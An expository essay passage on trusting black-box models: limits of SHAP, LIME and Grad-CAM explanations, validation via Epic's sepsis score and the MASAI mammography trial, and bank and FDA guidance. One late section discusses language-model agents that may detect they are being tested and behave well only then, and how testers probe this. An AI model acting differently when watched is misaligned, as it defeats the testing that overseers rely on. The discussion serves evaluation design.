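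Even a model with one input shows the problem. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant with a credit score of 600 a 70% chance of repaying a loan, while the average over all applicants is 50%. Completeness requires the explanation to attribute the whole difference, 20 percentage points, to the score. The explanation would be the same for a model in which the predicted chance rises above 600 and for one in which it falls just above 600, with differences elsewhere keeping the average at 50%. An applicant who took the explanation as advice to raise their score slightly would improve their predicted chance under the first model and reduce it under the second.

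Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. Someone might use the contributions to judge whether a model has some behavior near a given case, such as responding to a watermark. Whatever rule they use,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behavior in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out in a model that doesn't. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, for a sum of 1, so in the worst case the explanation is no better than a coin toss.

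To check whether real networks are easier to explain than the worst case, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other simple methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, and a network may respond much more clearly to a whole letter.

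The researchers recommend a more direct test: change the input many times and see how the model's output changes. Suppose a watermark might cover ten pixels, and the model's output can't change faster than a known limit. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would have an over 90% chance of detecting a model that is sensitive to those pixels, with no false alarms.

DeGrave and colleagues made their saliency maps with an extension of Integrated Gradients, so the theorem applies to those maps. The maps alone could not have established that the network used the markers. Swapping the markers tested this directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

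### How much of a model an explanation conveys

If an explanation describes a model well, we should be able to predict the model's answers from it. Selbæk and Hammer automated this test. For each input, they drew a curve of its average contribution at each value. To predict the model's answer for a new case, they read one point off every curve and added the points up. On 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions and the LIME curves for 54%. LIME did badly partly because its slopes were too small, and rescaling the curves raised its figure to 76%.

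They also measured how well the same curves predicted the real outcome. The table gives the average AUC for the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 0.883 |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model. A user who keeps the black box gains 0.017 in AUC, and the SHAP curves show nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model does.

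But the black boxes' extra accuracy comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, and curves that we read separately and add up can't show these. The curves therefore show roughly what the additive model would have captured and omit what makes the black box better. If a network had learned that low oxygen matters only for patients in one ward, the fault could be hard to see in the curves. The additive model in the comparison also had no terms for pairs of inputs, which Caruana and colleagues included in their pneumonia model, so an interpretable model might do better than 0.900.

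Selbæk and Hammer then damaged some explanations on purpose, by adding noise or shuffling the curves, and checked whether common measures of quality scored the intact versions higher. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs ranked the intact version higher only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. An explanation that names one or two causes is easy to read and believe, but it isn't necessarily faithful to the model.

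### Do methods that read activations do better?

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Other methods use a neural network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a case. Grad-CAM, a common method for images, combines the activations in a late layer into a map of the regions that raised the score.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP could warn a hospital that an individual diagnosis was wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given condition. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

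The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the score is 90/60 = 1.5. They measured how well this score separated correct alarms from false ones. At the first hospital, the Grad-CAM scores had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks, about the same as guessing. The networks' confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Combining the map score with confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011.

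In Hanoi, the map score made the combined warning worse for one network, because the rule had been learned at the first hospital, where alarms with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such alarms were more likely to be right. Keeping the half of that network's Hanoi alarms with the highest confidence would have cut the share that were false from 57% to 42%, compared with 50% for keeping the half with the most concentrated maps.

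A method that uses the network's activations did not do much better here. For networks of one common design, Chapagai and colleagues show that the underlying map is an exact rearrangement of the network's score, so it can't provide independent evidence about that score. Their measure is crude, though. A network that relied on the chest tube to detect a collapsed lung would get a high map score, because the tube is inside the chest.

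Spotting individual errors is also a different task from finding a fault in the network. To test whether activations help with the second task, researchers could train some networks to use a marker and others to ignore it, then have investigators who don't know which are which try to identify the faulty ones with and without access to the activations. The investigators would still have to examine cases that trigger the fault, which Shakhovska and colleagues did not do when they analyzed the rare-phrase model.

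### Accurate details that mislead

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether irrelevant detail could make people trust a plainly unfair model. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time on records of 20,000 candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8%.

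The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to three groups and showed each person eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second group also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was accurate, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

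People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When they made a mistake, they were following the model 89% of the time, compared with 75%. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the first group. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 on average, while the other two groups each rated it 4.8. Ratings for gender, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups that saw more. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its decisions.

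This small experiment showed that accurate facts about a model's data and performance can raise people's trust in it without revealing how it works. It didn't test LIME or SHAP, and the researchers deliberately left out measures of each input's importance, which could have revealed that the model used only race and gender. The results therefore don't show that faithful explanations mislead people.

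### When an explanation counts as evidence

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that these explanations are approximate, but argues that scientists can still use them to generate hypotheses, which they then test. The COVID-19 study worked this way. The saliency maps suggested that the markers mattered, which implied that swapping them would change the output more than swapping random patches. If it hadn't, the researchers would have had to drop the hypothesis. An explanation that passes such a test is good evidence of what affects the model's output, but deciding whether that influence is a fault takes knowledge of the subject, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

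Explanations are much harder to use as evidence that a model has no fault. Error Statistics points out that a method's failure to find a bias doesn't support the claim that the model is unbiased if the method had no chance of revealing one. Separate curves for each input can't rule out a faulty interaction between inputs, and a heat map can't rule out a shortcut based on the sharpness of the whole image. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even when an explanation gives an input a contribution of zero, this doesn't prove that the model ignores that input.

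A sensible-looking explanation of one prediction is useful only if it appears more often when the prediction is right. Suppose half of a network's alarms are correct, and the map looks sensible for 90% of the correct alarms and 85% of the false ones. Among alarms with a sensible map,

90/(90 + 85) = 51%

are correct. A doctor who sees such a map should be only one percentage point more confident than before, though she may feel much surer than that. To find out how much weight the maps deserve, her hospital would have to record how often they look sensible for correct and for false alarms, using its own patients.

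## Can testing in real use earn trust on its own?

A hospital can test a model in use, without any explanations, by recording how often the model's alarms are correct. If the record is good enough, doctors might not need explanations at all, as reliabilists would expect. But there are several ways to test a model in use, and a model that passes one test can fail another.

### Five tests in order

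Developers and hospitals can put a black box through five tests, each of which can catch faults that the one before it misses.

1. In external validation, testers score the finished model on records from a place, time or population that its developers didn't use. This can reveal that the model depends on one hospital's habits or definitions, which a held-out test on the developers' own records can't.
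2. In silent running, the model makes live predictions alongside current practice, but nobody sees them. Old records are often tidier than live ones, because results arrive late and staff correct mistakes afterwards. A silent run shows how the model does with the information available at the time, and how many alarms it would raise. Since nobody acts on the predictions, they can't alter the outcomes used to score them.
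3. In stress tests, people change the inputs on purpose, for example by deleting a blood test or using a different scanner. They can find a fault that would appear only in conditions that never arose during the silent run.
4. In a randomised trial, some patients receive care with the model and others without it. Even an accurate model may do no good if doctors ignore its alerts, receive them too late or stop checking for themselves.
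5. After adoption, the hospital monitors the model and keeps another way of doing the job as a fallback. Monitoring can catch problems that begin after the trial, such as a change in patients, equipment or software.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without first validating them on their own patients.

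### A sepsis score that did worse outside

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually interpret, but Epic kept the formula secret, so it was a black box to the hospitals, as COMPAS was to the courts.

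In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, based on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives the model's AUC as 63%, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it therefore flagged 33, along with about 240 patients who didn't have it.

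Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined it by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, though he says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises another study of the same model, in which accuracy depended on when the predictions were made. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they stopped counting once a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign of treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so the model did well mainly after doctors had begun to act.

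Wong and his colleagues later suggested that one cause was the use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so including the order is a form of leakage. Anyone who could see the list of inputs might have questioned that choice. The researchers who studied the timing didn't need the formula, only the times when each score appeared and when treatment began.

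Results also varied widely at other hospitals, which suggests that the poor result at Michigan wasn't just due to something unusual there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits to nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, the ones with the most to gain from a good warning.

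### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to interpret than logistic regression, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

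| New model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Most alarms are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan test, about 41 had sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them and 163 patients without sepsis.

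The second row of the table shows why each hospital has to do its own validation. Emory and Michigan use a model of the same name, but Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's cut-off of 37 than it did with a cut-off of 14.

The last row makes the model look worse than the AUCs do. Epic had found that scores from a patient's first hour were unstable if no blood count was available, and it advised ignoring them. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The AUCs don't measure how well the model would do for these patients, who made up nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases.

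When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. That is much higher than 0.47, although the definitions and hospitals differed. For the cases the model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

Even so, the ground truth depends on what doctors do. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model flagged a real case that every doctor missed, the study would have counted it as a false alarm.

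The new model's alerts were also live, so a doctor who responded quickly might have prevented sepsis and made a correct alarm look false. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests this was uncommon. But that also means the study found no sign that the alerts prevented sepsis, and it wasn't designed to test whether they saved lives.

Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

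### A trial of radiologists with software

A randomised trial can test whether a model helps patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on Sweden's MASAI trial, which compared breast cancer screening with and without AI support. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other, and later excluded 19 of them.

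In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using the software reduced reading work by 44%.

Screening results don't show which cancers were missed, so the researchers had to wait for later diagnoses. Their main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 82 in the group screened with AI support and 93 in the group screened without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

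MASAI was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The researchers set the margin at 20%. On the control group's rate, that would allow 1.76 × 1.2 = 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women. They then calculated the ratio of the two rates and its 95% confidence interval:

1.55/1.76 = 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

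The top of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Choosing the margin is a value judgement. An increase of 20% would have meant about 19 more interval cancers among some 53,000 women, which health officials would have to weigh against the radiologists' time.

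The evidence that AI support helps find more cancers is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

However, sensitivity can rise without a fall in interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/(338 + 93) = 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers may have gone on to cause harm if screening had missed them, and others may have grown too slowly ever to do so. Researchers would need longer follow-up to find out how many women benefited.

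Nobody had to understand the network for the trial to count as evidence. This supports the reliabilists, but the trial tested a combination of software, radiologists and rules for dividing the work, in one country's screening programme. It doesn't show that the software could work alone, or that AI support would work equally well where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram or where the radiologists have less experience.

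### Monitoring and a fallback

The MASAI results appeared more than four years after the first women joined, and software can change a lot in that time. If the maker retrains the network, the hospital has trial evidence only for the old version. It could repeat the external validation and the silent run fairly quickly, but another trial of the same kind would take years.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should rely mainly on validation when explaining a model is impractical or too expensive. They want tests before and after adoption, independent auditors, and fallback procedures such as human oversight. They would still require developers to explain their models when the cost is reasonable. They leave open how well anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

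Monitoring becomes harder once people act on a model's predictions. If doctors treat every flagged patient and prevent the illness, a good model will appear to raise false alarms. A hospital could avoid this by randomly withholding some alerts, but that may be unethical once it has reason to think the alerts help. It could also run an older model silently, as the four health systems did, which would at least show whether the new model's advantage over the older one was shrinking.

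A fallback also has to remain usable. If a screening programme employs fewer radiologists because software has reduced their work by 44%, it can't immediately return to double reading when the software fails.

### When nobody can check the answer

Doctors eventually learn which women had cancer, but astronomers can't check a picture of a black hole against the black hole itself. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, which record only scattered pieces of the information needed for an image. Many images fit the same data, so a program has to fill the gaps using assumptions about what the source looks like.

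Astronomers can still test such a program on synthetic data. They start with a known shape, calculate what the telescopes would record, add noise and see whether the program recovers the shape. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, the team prepared two of its conventional imaging programs on rings, crescents, disks and pairs of blobs, and on physical simulations. If a program turned a disk into a ring, its ring-shaped image of M87 would be weak evidence that the ring was real.

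*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can trust an opaque method if they train it on a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, keep track of the biases it might introduce, and test it first on a subject already studied by other means. Its results on anything new should also agree with those of independent methods.

A search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive largely met the first three conditions. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a network. The network flagged 2,487 more possible trails, and experts confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because an expert could look at each picture.

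Synthetic data are a weaker test, because they come from the astronomers' own theories. In one study, a network used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate, to within about 10%, how much matter its simulated universe contained. But networks trained on either of two sets of simulations failed on the other. Testing on only one set would have missed this failure.

Another method, PRIMO, learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail comes from patterns in the simulations and can't yet be checked with the telescopes, so the paper advises against relying on conclusions drawn from it. PRIMO also starts from an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the same observations, so its agreement with the earlier image is not fully independent.

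Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If each method produces a false feature 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will do so only 1% of the time. If a shared assumption causes the errors, both may do so 10% of the time.

None of the theory-driven simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy matched all 11 observational constraints, and astronomers don't know whether the error lies in the physics, the calculations or the measurements. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes this as a more serious kind of opacity than that of the learned methods.

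### Disasters too rare to count

Even when outcomes are easy to check, testers can learn little about very rare failures from a record with no failures in it. If a failure has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a tester who has seen no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

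If a disastrous failure never occurred in a group of 53,000 women, the size of the group in MASAI, that would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 18,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take three million cases without such a failure.

Often the cases aren't independent either. A bank may have a million loans on record, but in a recession many borrowers default together. If all the loans come from years of growth, the bank has no data on how borrowers behave in a recession. It can run a stress test with an imagined recession, but someone has to decide how jobs, house prices and interest rates would move together, and that takes some economic theory.

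An organisation can also limit the damage from a failure instead of trying to prove that failure is very unlikely. If a model fails for an afternoon, it can do less harm when it recommends loans for a person to review than when it pays out the money by itself.

### Systems that may detect a test

Every test in the sequence relies on the model behaving the same way in the test as in use. This is less certain for a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, because the files and messages it receives may reveal that the situation is artificial. Its good behavior might then depend on those clues, which are present throughout testing and absent in use. The separation theorem covers this case, with the clues in place of the scanner number.

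A silent run on real inputs would remove many of the clues that the system is being tested. But a system that sends emails or edits files can't easily run silently, since each step depends on the result of the last one. Testers have to either let it act in the real world or simulate the results of its actions, and the simulation may contain clues of its own.

Another approach is to remove a suspected sign of a test and see whether the behavior changes. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used a similar method on problems involving mathematics, logic and factual claims. They ran a language model ten times on each problem, and ten more times on versions with one part missing. They then trained a second model to predict, from a single run, how much each part had affected the answer. The second model was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and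 Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text. None of the parts removed were signs of a test, so the results don't show how often a system detects a test or what it does then. The second model is also a black box, and if it learned only from behavior in tests, it could be wrong about behavior in use.

### What two regulators ask for

In guidance issued in 2011, American bank supervisors asked banks for evidence of a model's "conceptual soundness", or roughly, that its design makes sense for its purpose. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps conceptual soundness as one of three parts of validation, along with comparing a model's output with real outcomes and monitoring it over time.

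The guidance says that examining the theory behind a model may be important for assessing conceptual soundness in some cases, while in others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank can therefore use benchmarking to address the conceptual soundness of a black box without anyone following its calculations. But if the black box and the other models were trained on data from the same years of economic growth, they may all fail in the same recession.

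The guidance also covers models that banks buy. Even if the seller keeps the code secret, the bank should learn about the model's design, data and performance, and keep checking its results. Many hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis score would have benefited from doing the same.

The guidance isn't binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The OCC, one of the other two agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

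The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a framework for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines credibility as evidence-based trust in a model's performance in a particular context of use. The document is non-binding, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026.

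The framework has seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for its role.

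In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake would also be serious, but staff measure a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium. Measuring samples lowers the risk without the manufacturer having to learn more about how the model works.

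The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks for "methodological transparency", such as a detailed account of how the company developed the model. For a high-risk model, it may request the inputs, design, parameters, training data and reasons for choosing that approach. A company could supply all of this for a neural network that nobody can interpret. The FDA adapted the early steps of its process from an engineering standard written for physics-based models, so it asks about influence and harm in much the same way for black-box models.

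The framework doesn't cover software that diagnoses patients, such as the mammography network. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate generative AI medical devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.
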